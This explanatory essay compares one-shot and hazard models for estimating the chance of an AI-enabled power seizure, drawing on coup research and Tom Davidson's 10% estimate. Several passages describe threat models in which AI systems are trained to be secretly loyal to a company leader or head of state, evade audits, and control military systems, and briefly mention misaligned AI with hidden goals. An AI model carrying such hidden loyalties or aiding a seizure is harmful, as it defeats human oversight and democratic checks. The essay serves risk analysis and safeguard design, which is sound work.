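# One-shot and hazard models of AI-enabled power seizure

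## What are the two models, and what do they estimate?

In an AI-enabled power seizure, a person or small group illegitimately takes control of a state with decisive help from advanced AI. Two simple models estimate the chance that a seizure succeeds before lasting safeguards are in place. A one-shot model has a single decision point, at which someone either attempts a seizure or doesn't, and any attempt succeeds or fails. In a hazard model, the danger is present for as long as the world has powerful AI without adequate safeguards, and the probability of a seizure builds up over that time.

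### The event

According to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the people best placed to carry out such a seizure are leaders of the projects that build the most advanced AI, heads of state, and military officials. They have in mind AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Rulers and plotters have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse to help. AI systems that did the same work on one person's orders would remove that check, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a seizure could then happen even in an established democracy. Mature democracies almost never have coups, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

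The definition requires AI to play a decisive role, so a junta that only uses a chatbot to draft its communiqués does not qualify. It also excludes an AI system taking power for itself, a separate danger usually called AI takeover. The definition covers the seizure of a single state. Davidson and colleagues worry that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could let its leaders go on to control the rest of the world, but 80,000 Hours point out that there may be a long path from seizing one institution to a world in which a few people make all the important decisions.

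Political scientists use "coup" more strictly than writers on AI do. After comparing 14 earlier studies, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive, with or without violence. The attempt succeeds if they seize power and hold it for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet plot, which deposed Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure.

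This definition would cover a general who used autonomous weapons to remove a president, but not a president who used them to stay in office, because Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, in which the sitting leader takes powers that the constitution denies him. They removed 52 such events from their list of candidates. The definition also excludes the head of an AI company who holds no state post. This makes it hard to take a rate from the coup record, which omits two of the kinds of people who most worry Davidson and colleagues.

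The definitions also differ on legality. In 1962 the Syrian premier Khaled el-Azm dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne judge these moves constitutional, so they do not count them as a coup. A definition based on illegitimacy is broader and vaguer. It can include a leader who uses AI to find gaps in the law and dismantles the checks on his office through a series of lawful steps, though people will disagree about when his actions became illegitimate.

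Powell and Thyne also require an attempt to be overt. They exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments have a motive to invent them, so they do not count the alleged plot for which Haiti arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000. With AI, much of a seizure could happen out of sight, for instance if somebody built military systems that were secretly loyal to him. It may not even start as a seizure, since Davidson and colleagues think that in the most plausible scenarios the person at first seeks much more moderate amounts of power. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, executives of two AI companies steer a government council through the AI systems that advise it, until by 2035 they could take control outright but have no need to. It is hard to say when, or whether, that became a seizure.

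Both models need an event that either happens or does not, so a forecaster has to set thresholds for what counts. Powell and Thyne concede that their seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A week also seems short for AI-enabled power seizure, since Davidson and colleagues think its worst feature is that the new rulers might stay in power permanently.

### The window

The window is the period in which AI makes such a seizure feasible and lasting safeguards are not yet in place. Nobody knows when it opens. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years. They also cited a 2023 survey of experts in which the median date for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition.

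When the window closes depends largely on what people do. Davidson and colleagues want rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the best systems in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist with a coup. If companies and governments managed that, and the safeguards held, the window would have zero length. But Davidson and colleagues also see a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to power, which is why the definition includes the word "lasting". A successful seizure can also close the window if the new rulers use AI to keep everyone else from taking power.

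A single probability for the whole window is useful mainly because decisions involve trade-offs. Davidson and colleagues advise governments against merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. To follow this advice, a government must compare the risk of a seizure with those other risks, and a figure such as "1% a year" is of little use for that without the number of years it covers.

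A bounded period also makes a forecast easier to check. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which concerns AI takeover and not seizure by humans, uses 2070 as its end date because Carlsmith wanted to keep in mind that he and many of his readers should live to see his claims confirmed or falsified. A window is harder to check than a calendar date because its start and end are matters of judgment, and people could argue for years over whether it had closed.

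There is no series of past AI-enabled seizures to count, so their probability cannot be measured as a frequency. The philosopher Toby Ord described the general problem when Fitch interviewed him about his book *The Precipice* (2020). To pin down a chance of one percent, Ord said, a scientist might need a thousand trials with ten occurrences among them. No such series can exist for a catastrophe that would end humanity's prospects, so one has to use "evidential probabilities", which are judgments based on the best available evidence and some inductive reasoning. A seizure of one state need not be a catastrophe of that size, but the evidence for its probability is indirect in the same way.

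### The one-shot model

The formula is a single multiplication:

P = a × s

Here a is the chance that somebody makes an attempt, and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, given that it takes place. If a is 20% and s is 25%, then P is 5%. (Those figures only show the arithmetic; they come from no forecast.)

Since s is conditional on an attempt, the formula does not require the two factors to be independent, and they probably are not. Davidson and colleagues remark that leaders might only contemplate a seizure when they see a clear opportunity, in which case those who try will tend to have good odds. The right value for s is then the share of attempts that succeed, which can be a good deal higher than the chance that an average general or chief executive would have if he tried.

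Roughly, *a* reflects an actor's willingness to attempt a seizure, and *s* reflects his ability to organise an attempt and carry it through. But ability also affects *a*, because someone who cannot organise an attempt never makes one. *AI-Enabled Coups* is mostly about ability and makes no claim about how many people would actually seek power in this way, so a forecaster needs another source for the value of *a*.

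Forecasts about AI often use longer chains of this sort. Carlsmith warns that his assigns subjective probabilities to imprecisely defined claims in a multi-step argument. A two-step chain has fewer steps that could be wrong, but each step has to cover more.

The formula has no time variable, so it gives the same *P* for a six-month window as for a twenty-year one, unless the forecaster decides that a longer window makes an attempt more likely and raises *a* by hand.

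### The hazard model

If thieves each month take 2% of the bicycles still locked outside a railway station, that 2% is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. Of a hundred bicycles, 98 remain after one month, about 96 after two, and 78 or 79 after a year. A bicycle's survival probability is the chance that it is still there after a given time. For twelve months it is 0.98^12, or 78.5%, so the chance of theft within the year is 21.5%. Adding up twelve monthly risks of 2% gives 24%, which is a little too high because it counts bicycles that have already been stolen as still at risk.

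For a power seizure, let h be the hazard rate per year and T the length of the window in years. Cut the window into n short pieces. The chance of a seizure in any one piece, if none has happened before, is about hT/n, and the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − hT/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the pieces get shorter, this product approaches exp(−hT), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. That is the survival probability for the whole window. The chance of a seizure is the remainder:

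P = 1 − exp(−hT)

With an illustrative rate of 2% a year, P is 9.5% for a window of 5 years, 18% for 10 years and 33% for 20 years. When hT is small, P is close to hT, and doubling the window almost doubles the risk. Each later year adds less to P because it only matters if no seizure has happened by then.

A constant rate is a convenience. One would expect the rate to climb as AI systems improve and to fall as safeguards arrive, and the general formula allows for any such path:

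P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

Here h(t) is the rate at time t, and the integral adds it up over the window. Suppose the rate is 1% a year for two years, 4% a year for the next two, and 1% again in the fifth. The total is 11%, and P is 10.4%. A steady 2.2% a year for five years gives the same P, because P depends only on the total. But anyone deciding when to put safeguards in place will care a lot that the rate is higher in the third and fourth years.

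Neither version of the formula has a separate term for attempts. The rate h combines how often people try with how often they succeed, so it reflects both disposition and ability. The one-shot model allows only one attempt, but in the hazard model the window stays open after a failure, and the same person or somebody else may try again the following year.

### State risk and step risk

Two terms from the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) fit this contrast well. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another, and its size does not in general depend on how long the move takes. The EA Forum reference entry *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with asteroids. If nobody deflects them, a collision by 2030 is more likely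 than one by 2029.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), though some mentions are older. The EA Forum cites a 2013 talk by Beckstead, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, which compares work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's general capacity to handle whatever challenges arise. Ord discusses the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* under the name "transition risk".

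The distinction has been relevant to speed from the start. Fitch suggested to Ord that state risks need to be addressed as fast as possible and transition risks managed as sustainably as possible. Bostrom was wary of fast progress in computer hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's discussion of his book, a big reason was that he thought the state risks of life before advanced AI were low relative to the step risk from AI itself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The operation is a step risk, the untreated illness is a state risk, and the patient has to weigh one against the other.

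In these terms, a one-shot model treats an AI-enabled power seizure as a step risk and a hazard model treats it as a state risk, because the one-shot formula has no T in it. It is less clear which treatment is right. The EA Forum calls AI risk perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, but this refers to existential risk from AI in general. A person who wants to take over a country can wait for the right moment, and the opportunity might last for years. Ord describes the present era as a walk along a narrow ledge with a drop on one side. This image has something of both kinds of risk, since the walker is passing from one place to another but can fall at any point.

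The choice of model can change both the estimate and the decisions based on it. Suppose both models give a 10% probability of a power seizure for a window of the length forecasters expect, but the window turns out to be twice as long. The one-shot estimate stays at 10%, while the hazard estimate, at the same constant rate, rises to 19%. Under the hazard model, a government that could shorten the window would therefore have a reason to do so that the one-shot model leaves out.

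## What does research on coups say about who tries and who succeeds?

The one-shot formula separates the chance of an attempt from the chance that it succeeds, and coup researchers have long made a similar division. In a 1962 book, Samuel Finer distinguished soldiers' disposition to intervene in politics from their opportunity to do so, which could come from circumstances such as a civil war, a government's reliance on its army in wartime, or public admiration for the army. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, found the same division in later writers. Edward Luttwak, for instance, argued in 1968 that a coup is possible only if few people take part in politics, no foreign power can thwart the plotters, and the state's institutions have a single political centre.

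Research on the motives for coups focused on soldiers' grievances. Thompson argued in 1973 that armies remove governments that threaten the military's interests as an organisation, while Samuel Decalo later put more weight on the selfish aims of individual soldiers. The 2008 coup in Mauritania fits either account, since it followed the dismissal of the heads of each branch of the armed forces.

The terms disposition and ability come from Peter Feaver's 1999 review of research on relations between soldiers and civilian governments. Feaver divided the methods governments use to control their armies into those that make soldiers less willing to subvert that control and those that make them less able to. Ability is narrower than Finer's opportunity because it leaves out the public mood and covers only what soldiers need to organise and carry out a plot. The narrower term suits coups because many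 succeed or fail before the public knows anything is happening.

The split also affects how much a forecaster can infer from a long period without coups. When Belkin and Schofer wrote, neither France nor Syria had had a successful coup for more than thirty years. They argued that strong civilian institutions and the rule of law leave Western democracies with little risk to begin with. In Syria the risk was high, and the regime held it down with patronage, rival armed forces and an officer corps stacked with favoured ethnic groups. If the regime had stopped doing this, conspiracies would probably have followed. A count of past coups would be the same whether nobody wanted one or nobody could manage one.

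### Powell's account of coup-proofing

Feaver complained that scholars rarely compared their explanations systematically. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, a 2012 article by Jonathan Powell, who compiled the list of coups with Thyne, tests separately what leads to coup attempts and what makes them succeed. His doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), does so at greater length and asks whether coup-proofing works, meaning the steps rulers take to protect themselves from their own soldiers.

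He assumes that plotters compare what they could win with what failure would cost. Failed plotters usually face prison, exile or execution, and others may suffer with them. Kenya purged the officer corps of the branch responsible for a failed coup, and in Liberia a failed coup led to massacres of the ethnic groups associated with it. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, write the plotter's calculation as

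E(U) = p × B + (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance of removing the leader, B is the payoff from success, and C is the payoff from failure, which is negative. A rational officer attempts a coup if E(U) is greater than the value of his present position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 to him, failure −30, and his present position 0. He then needs a chance of success above 75%. If the ruler raises his pay until his present position is worth 2, he needs more than 80%. So a ruler can deter him by lowering p or by improving his present position.

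Rulers lower p mainly by dividing their forces. A ruler can build up a presidential guard or a paramilitary police force outside the army's chain of command, a strategy political scientists call counterbalancing. Plotters must then recruit from several organisations that distrust one another, or expect to fight the ones they leave out. When part of Kenya's air force tried to seize power in 1982, the General Service Unit, the country's only paramilitary force, crushed the attempt. But division can also backfire. Most of Uganda's army did not support Idi Amin's coup against Milton Obote, but Obote had split his security forces so thoroughly that they could not unite to defend him.

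Good pay and modern tanks make soldiers less disposed to attempt a coup because they have less to gain from a change of government. Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia even gave his troops subsidised beer. But soldiers with more resources should also be better at carrying out coups, so Powell expected these benefits to make attempts rarer and more likely to succeed.

Purges should affect both the disposition to attempt a coup and the ability to carry one out. A ruler who replaces officers of doubtful loyalty with members of his own ethnic group gets an army with less reason to rebel, and usually a less competent one. But the officers he is pushing out have a reason to act while they still can. The Kenyan airmen who attempted a coup in 1982 came mostly from the Luo and Kikuyu, at a time when President Moi was filling the armed forces with his fellow Kalenjin.

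Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in Zaire in 1965 and held it for over thirty years, used all of these methods. At first he tried to build a professional army and sent hundreds of officers to Western military schools. In October 1966 the high command pressed him into dismissing his prime minister, Colonel Leonard Mulamba, and Mobutu began to fear the army he was building. Spending per soldier rose from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975, but a growing share went to graft instead of training. He created rival forces such as the Special Presidential Division and the Civil Guard, and by 1980 Zaire was in the 90th percentile on two measures of how divided a state's forces were. He also dismissed, and often executed, experienced, Western-trained officers and promoted men from his own Ngbandi group.

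This left Mobutu with an army that could hardly fight. During the 1977 rebellion in Shaba province, he kept his best units in the capital and sent the troops at the front 16,000 cases of Coca-Cola to raise their morale. It took 1,500 Moroccan soldiers to rescue him. Steven Metz, writing for the US Army War College in 1996, concluded that the rival forces had not prevented coup attempts but had kept them from succeeding. Powell objects that Metz counted plots that nobody put into operation. In Powell's data, an attempt requires an overt move, and by that definition Mobutu's system deterred people from trying at all. The same history can therefore support the claim that rival forces deter coup attempts or the claim that they make attempts fail, depending on what counts as an attempt.

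### Why attempts and outcomes need a joint estimate

Roughly 45% of recorded coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded, but the people who try are a selected group, so an average general's chances may be much worse.

In another invented example, 20 of 100 generals have a 70% chance of success and the other 80 have a 10% chance, for an average of 22%. If generals act only when their odds are better than even, only the first 20 try, and 70% of recorded attempts succeed. If the ruler then creates a guard that halves everyone's chances, even the best-placed generals have only a 35% chance, so nobody tries. The guard has prevented every attempt, but a study of success rates alone would miss this because there would be no later attempts to compare with the earlier ones. Higher pay can have the opposite effect, raising the success rate without making anyone more capable. In the earlier calculation,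 a pay rise increased the odds an officer required from 75% to 80%. If only the better-placed officers still try, a larger share of attempts succeed.

Powell's remedy is a two-stage selection model, a method the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. The first equation uses every country and year in the data to estimate the chance of at least one coup attempt. The second uses only the cases with an attempt to estimate the chance of success. The model allows for unobserved causes that affect both chances. For example, if a president has quietly lost the loyalty of his bodyguards, an attempt is more likely to happen and more likely to succeed. An analyst who estimated the second equation alone might attribute that success to something observable, such as the size of the army. According to Powell, *Coups and Conflict* was the first study to apply such a model to a large international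 sample of coups, and others have followed. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper, uses a similar pair of equations because plotters choose whether to attempt a coup.

The correction is most convincing when some variable affects whether people attempt a coup but not whether they succeed. Powell's two equations contain almost the same variables, so the correction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the statistical distribution. It is also somewhat unclear which model he ran, because he describes two linked probit equations (a standard form for yes-or-no outcomes), but the notes under his results tables call them logistic regressions.

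### What Powell found

The article covers 1961 to 2000. The dissertation covers 151 states from 1962 to 2008 and is the source of the following results. Each effect size in the table is the change Powell estimates when a country moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile on the measure. "No clear effect" means the estimate was not statistically significant even at the 10% level.

| Measure | Chance of an attempt in a given year | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
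| --- | --- | --- |
| Military spending per soldier | Falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | Falls (size not stated) |
| Armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers | Falls by 31% | No clear effect |
| Paramilitaries as a share of all forces | No clear effect | Falls by 31% |
| Number of separate ground forces | No clear effect | Falls from 77% to 22% |
| Counterbalancing index | No clear effect | Falls from 69% to 36% |
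| Ethnic purges | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Cuts in troop numbers | No clear effect | No clear effect |

This fits the theory only in part. Money affects who tries and structure affects who succeeds, but money also lowered the chance of success, which Powell had expected it to raise. He suggests that a well-funded army as a whole has enough reason to resist a coup that some of its members start.

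The structural results are large but uncertain. All three are significant only at the 10% level, and they rest on few coups: 231 for the paramilitary share, 141 for the number of ground forces and 83 for the counterbalancing index. The index data end in 1986, and about three-quarters of them are interpolated.

Barriers that halve a coup's chance of success have no visible effect on attempts, which is also odd if plotters weigh their odds as carefully as Powell assumes. One likely reason is that rulers who fear a coup build the most barriers. Belkin and Schofer found that regimes with a higher risk of a coup divide their armies more, which would hide some of the deterrence. Another likely reason is that soldiers sometimes think the status quo is worse than a coup attempt with poor odds. In March 2012 Mali's army of 7,350 faced a paramilitary force of 7,800, including an elite presidential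 guard. The army's soldiers attempted a coup anyway, because the alternative was to keep fighting Tuareg rebels who had just received well-armed reinforcements from Libya.

Powell's other accounts are more favourable to structural barriers. The article's abstract calls both strategies effective deterrents of "coup activity", which could mean attempts, successes or both. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) cites the 2012 work as evidence that counterbalancing undermines the ability to attempt a coup. *Leader Survival Strategies* (Powell 2017) lists seven studies, including his own, in which coup-proofing reduced the likelihood of coups. The dissertation's lack of an effect on attempts is therefore weak evidence that barriers do not deter.

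### The guardianship dilemma

The worry that a well-equipped army will be good at coups is a case of the guardianship dilemma, which is that an army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to seize it. A government with a dangerous neighbour seems forced to choose between risking defeat and risking a coup.

In formal models of the dilemma, officers also consider the hostile neighbour when deciding whether to attempt a coup. Officers who take over the state also take over its war, perhaps with an army that the coup has divided. In the formula above, a bigger army raises p, but a stronger enemy lowers B, because the plotters might soon lose what they had won. On balance, a serious threat can make the army more loyal. The danger arises when the ruler arms his generals heavily against a threat that they privately think is small, because this raises p without lowering B in their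 view.

### Benefits, strength and information

Both the dilemma and Powell's model treat the plotters more or less as one person. But a real coup needs many people to join, and each wants to know what the others will do. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) builds this problem into its estimates with a global game, a model of coordination in which each player has a slightly different, imperfect view of the situation. The paper starts from the observation that coup attempts have become somewhat rarer over the decades while the success rate has stayed fairly level. Stronger regimes could explain the decline, but so could smaller rewards for rebels or changes in what plotters know.

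The game has two stages. In the first, potential participants learn the average benefit of a successful coup, b, measured against a cost of failure that Baker and colleagues set at 1. If b is positive, an attempt takes place. In the second, each person receives a noisy private signal about the strength of the regime, θ, which is the share of potential participants who must join if the coup is to succeed. People join if the regime looks weak enough to them. In the simplest version the noise shrinks towards zero, and the coup succeeds whenever θ is at or below the threshold

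θ* = b / (1 + b)

A coup can topple a regime that would fall to half of the potential participants if b is 1, and one that would fall only to three-quarters if b is 3. A larger prize therefore makes an attempt both more likely and more likely to succeed, because more people are willing to risk joining. This may explain why, in Powell's results, higher spending per soldier lowered both the likelihood of an attempt and its chance of success. Soldiers content with their pay are less likely to start a coup or to join somebody else's.

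The data come from the Cline Center's coup project and cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. They include 10,764 combinations of country and year, 839 of them with an attempt, but gaps in the other variables leave only 5,076 for the main estimates. Higher income, faster growth, democracy and a long-lived regime are all associated with lower benefits from a coup, and protests with higher ones. A rough calculation from the coefficients suggests that, in a country with an 8% chance of an attempt per year (about the average), doubling income per head would lower that chance to a little over 6%, while a five-point drop in growth would instead raise it to about 9%.

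Estimates for regime strength are much less precise, because they draw only on years with a coup attempt. Contrary to expectation, regimes with more coup-proofing appear weaker. This estimate is significant at the 1% level in one version of the model, at the 10% level in another and not significant in a third. Baker and colleagues think the result may arise because governments in danger are the ones that adopt coup-proofing. They do not claim that any of their variables causes or prevents coups.

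Separating benefits from strength also depends on the strong assumption that an attempt takes place whenever b is positive, however strong the regime is. The model therefore has to treat anything that makes attempts rarer as a lower benefit. A general who wants to be president but doesn't try because the palace guard would stop him is counted as having little to gain. Powell's plotters, by contrast, consider their chances first. The model's estimates therefore cannot be used to determine how many coups are not attempted for lack of will and how many for lack of means.

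The fuller version of the model estimates the noise in people's signals, which requires a measure of how many people took part. Baker and colleagues count coups labelled conspiratorial in the dataset as weak attacks and those labelled popular as strong ones. All 198 weak attacks failed, 71 of the 82 strong ones succeeded, and the 559 in between succeeded 55% of the time. The estimated noise is about as large as the variation in regime strength, so people who join a coup know little about their chances. Attempts would then be less closely selected by their odds of success than in the example of the 100 generals, where everyone knew his own odds. The measure of participation is crude, and a coup's outcome may affect it, since a coup that fails early may look like a narrow conspiracy only because it had no time to attract supporters.

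### How far the evidence reaches

Many factors that published studies link to coups lose that link when the other variables in the regression change. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 factors on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They checked whether each factor's result held alongside a core of commonly accepted variables and different combinations of up to three others. Most factors failed this test, which took more than three million regressions. The researchers identify slow economic growth, previous coups and other forms of political violence as particularly conducive to coups. They note that the test is strict and that a factor that fails it may still matter. They studied only coup attempts, not whether the attempts succeeded.

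Powell also links attempts to previous coups, estimating a 38% chance of an attempt in the year after a coup and about 5% after ten quiet years. The studies disagree about the economy. Powell found no clear effect of growth on attempts, and the effect of national wealth disappeared once he controlled for spending per soldier. He concludes that wealth matters because it pays for coup-proofing. That may be right, but rich countries also spend more per soldier, so the effects of wealth and spending are hard to separate statistically.

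Even when a factor robustly predicts coups, it may be unclear whether it affects plotters' disposition or their ability. Gassebner and colleagues discuss weak growth as helping plotters coordinate and expect success, which concerns ability, but Baker and colleagues estimate that it raises the benefits of a coup, which concerns disposition.

Disposition is the harder of the two to measure. Powell would have liked data on pay cuts and forced resignations, but journalists tend to report such grievances only after a coup, so there is no comparable record of armies that had grievances but didn't attempt one. Belkin and Schofer left officers' grievances out of their index of coup risk, partly because nobody can measure them across many countries. Spending per soldier is a poor substitute because it also pays for training and equipment, and the money may never reach ordinary soldiers. Under Robert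 Mugabe, 68% of Zimbabwe's military spending went on officers' allowances.

Nearly all of this evidence is about soldiers. Powell measures military budgets, armoured vehicles and paramilitary units. Ability in these studies largely means being able to get other armed people to join in or stand aside, and Davidson and colleagues fear AI could replace those people. There is no comparable record of heads of technology companies trying to take over a state, or considering it and holding back.

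## How is a one-shot estimate made?

Forecasters have no record of past cases to count, so they have to judge the chance of an attempt and the chance of success directly. Tom Davidson, first author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, did this in an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked how high the risk was for the United States, Davidson said 10%, a figure he called "very made up" and about the same as his estimate for AI takeover.

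### Davidson's two steps

Asked to explain the 10%, Davidson began by saying that a very small number of companies will probably develop superintelligent AI. He said the government could gain a lot of control over its use, because it has a monopoly on force and a large national security apparatus. If the government holds back, he expects power to stay concentrated in the companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks. He also thinks those executives will probably use AI to increase their own influence at the margin. As an example, he said Elon Musk was altering the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it promoted political views Musk liked.

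Davidson was less sure of two further steps. One is whether a company leader ever decides to do something "really egregious", such as training AI systems to be secretly loyal to him. The leader may find that a step too far, or the world may have put checks in place by the time it becomes possible. The other is whether the plan would work. Davidson would not put either step above 50%, and suggested 40% for each:

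0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

Davidson did not work out the product, saying only that it put him in the rough range of 10%. The gap between 16% and 10% could come from the conditions he thinks likely but not certain. Three conditions with an 85% chance each, for example, would all hold 61% of the time, which would lower 16% to just under 10%. But he gave those conditions no numbers, and he had named 10% before he listed any steps, so the multiplication is better read as a check on his initial guess than as the source of the figure.

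It is also a loose check. If each step has a probability of 30%, the product is 9%, and if each has a probability of 50%, the most Davidson would allow, the product is 25%. Few people could say with confidence which of these values is right for a decision that no chief executive has yet faced.

The two steps correspond only roughly to *a* and *s* in the one-shot formula, because Davidson's first step covers safeguards as well as the leader's disposition. Good safeguards could lower *a* without making anyone less ambitious.

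Davidson has doubts about success because of several practical obstacles. If a company trained a secretly loyal model and somebody kept a copy, a better test could expose the plot five years later. A general-purpose model is also unlikely to control weapons directly, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised military systems and leave all of them open to the plotters' control, while contractors and military security staff looked for flaws. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

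Plotters may not need most of the army. Davidson argues that secretly controlling 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Small forces have staged coups without AI. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967.

### Adding a second route

Davidson's two steps estimate the chance that a company leader seizes power. While explaining them, he said the total should perhaps be higher, because a head of state could also seize power and "maybe you actually just want to add those up". He gave no separate figure for a head of state. If that chance were also 16%, the total would be 32%.

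Addition is exact if each 16% is the chance that the route produces the first successful seizure, since only one can be first. Davidson's reasoning looks at a route on its own, however, and then a plain sum counts twice the cases in which either route would have succeeded. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.84 × 0.84) = 0.294

or about 29%. The difference is small for two routes and grows as a forecaster lists more of them. Seven routes at 16% each add up to an impossible 112%, while the formula for independent routes gives 70%.

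It is also doubtful that the two routes are independent, since both depend on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and strict rules for military AI would obstruct both. If they would succeed in exactly the same circumstances, the second adds nothing and the total stays at 16%.

The routes can also hinder each other. A president who feared a company coup would want to prevent it. A second AI company adds another possible plotter, but it can also restrain the first. Davidson suggests that two companies with separately trained models could audit each other's systems for secret loyalties, or that the military could let one company's AI control a robot and the other company's AI shut it down.

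There is also little reason to give both routes the same 16%. A president could act openly by arguing that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, and Davidson is not confident that American law as written would forbid this. The president would then avoid the technical problem of hiding a loyalty and much of the risk of getting caught. But a company has exclusive access to its best AI by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get the same access. Davidson saw considerations on both sides and did not say which route was likelier.

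His estimate covers only the United States. He thinks the risk from the head of state is very large in China and Russia, where the ruler has already completed half or more of the steps. In a one-shot estimate, a completed step has a probability of 1, so it doesn't lower the product.

### Other published figures

Davidson had also said 10% a month earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), when the host, Gus Docker, asked about the next 30 years. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed 10% for the United States, and perhaps 2% if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends. He based the 10% on rapid AI progress, a lack of interest in regulating AI companies, and weak institutional constraints on the president. The figure is a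 single overall judgement rather than a one-shot estimate, because he did not break it into the probability of an attempt and the probability that the attempt succeeds.

Other prominent writers on the subject avoid giving an overall number. 80,000 Hours say only that the probability of extreme power concentration is high enough to be very concerning. They cite a forecast on the prediction website Metaculus of a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. A forecaster could use that as one step in a longer chain, though fielding such a weapon is neither an attempt to seize power nor a successful seizure. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, states in his essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

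Davidson's two-step estimate seems to be the only one-shot estimate of AI-enabled power seizure published in 2025 or 2026. The nearest precedent is Carlsmith's longer chain of steps for AI takeover, which gave a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. According to a summary of his report, *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, he raised this to more than 10% a year later. An estimate that can double within a year probably indicates little more than the risk's order of magnitude.

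### When the two factors move together

P = a × s always holds if *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, given that somebody makes one, so errors in the estimate come from the values a forecaster puts in for *a* and *s*.

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.4, so that P is 8%. (The numbers in this and the following examples are invented.) Then somebody finds an easier way to subvert military AI, and *s* doubles to 0.8. If *a* stays at 0.2, P doubles to 16%. But if plotters weigh their chances, as Powell's theory assumes, better odds will tempt more of them. If *a* also doubles, to 0.4, P is 32%, four times what it was. In this example *a* is always half of *s*, so

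P = 0.5 × s²

The same relation makes safeguards more valuable than they look. A measure that halves *s* also halves *a*, and removes three-quarters of the risk.

Davidson believes there is such a link. He told 80,000 Hours that military coups have been common when people can get away with them, and he expects something similar with secret loyalties. For most of a period of very rapid AI progress, a company leader who asked for an analysis of a plan to create one might learn that he would probably get caught. Once the AI could reliably hide the loyalty, his chance of success would jump and his main reason for holding back would disappear.

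The link may be weaker than this. Powell found no clear sign that barriers to success reduce attempts. If *a* barely responds to the odds of success, the estimate in the example should be closer to 16% than to 32%.

Even if nobody responds to the odds, a forecaster's uncertainty about the future can tie the factors together. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with few safeguards and one with many:

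| World | Chance of being in it | a | s | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few safeguards | 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 49% |
| Many safeguards | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% |

Both factors average 0.4, the value Davidson chose, and multiplying the averages gives 16%, but the true chance is 25%. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.09, which accounts for the difference.

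The formula still holds in this example. The 0.4 chance of success in the last row is for an average world, but seven out of eight attempts happen in the world with few safeguards. The chance that an actual attempt succeeds is 0.25 / 0.4, or 62.5%, and multiplying this by the 0.4 chance of an attempt gives the correct 25%.

Davidson's 40% for the second step needs no correction if he was picturing a leader who had already gone ahead with the plan, in the kind of world where leaders do. If he was averaging over every way the future might go, the product of his estimates is too low. His phrase "would actually work out" fits the first reading somewhat better, but he was speaking off the cuff.

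Misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, could move the factors in the same direction or in opposite ones. Filan argued that a leader who can give an AI a hidden loyalty should worry that it already has another one. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, so even a 1 in 20 chance that his coup would end in AI takeover might deter him. Davidson was not convinced, because the company's internal tests might be good enough to reassure its leader and because he expects companies to deploy their AI widely anyway. But he accepted that a plotter would need to push his AI into the military faster than his rivals, and that doubts about the AI would then hold the plotter back. 80,000 Hours also lists this fear among the reasons power might stay distributed.

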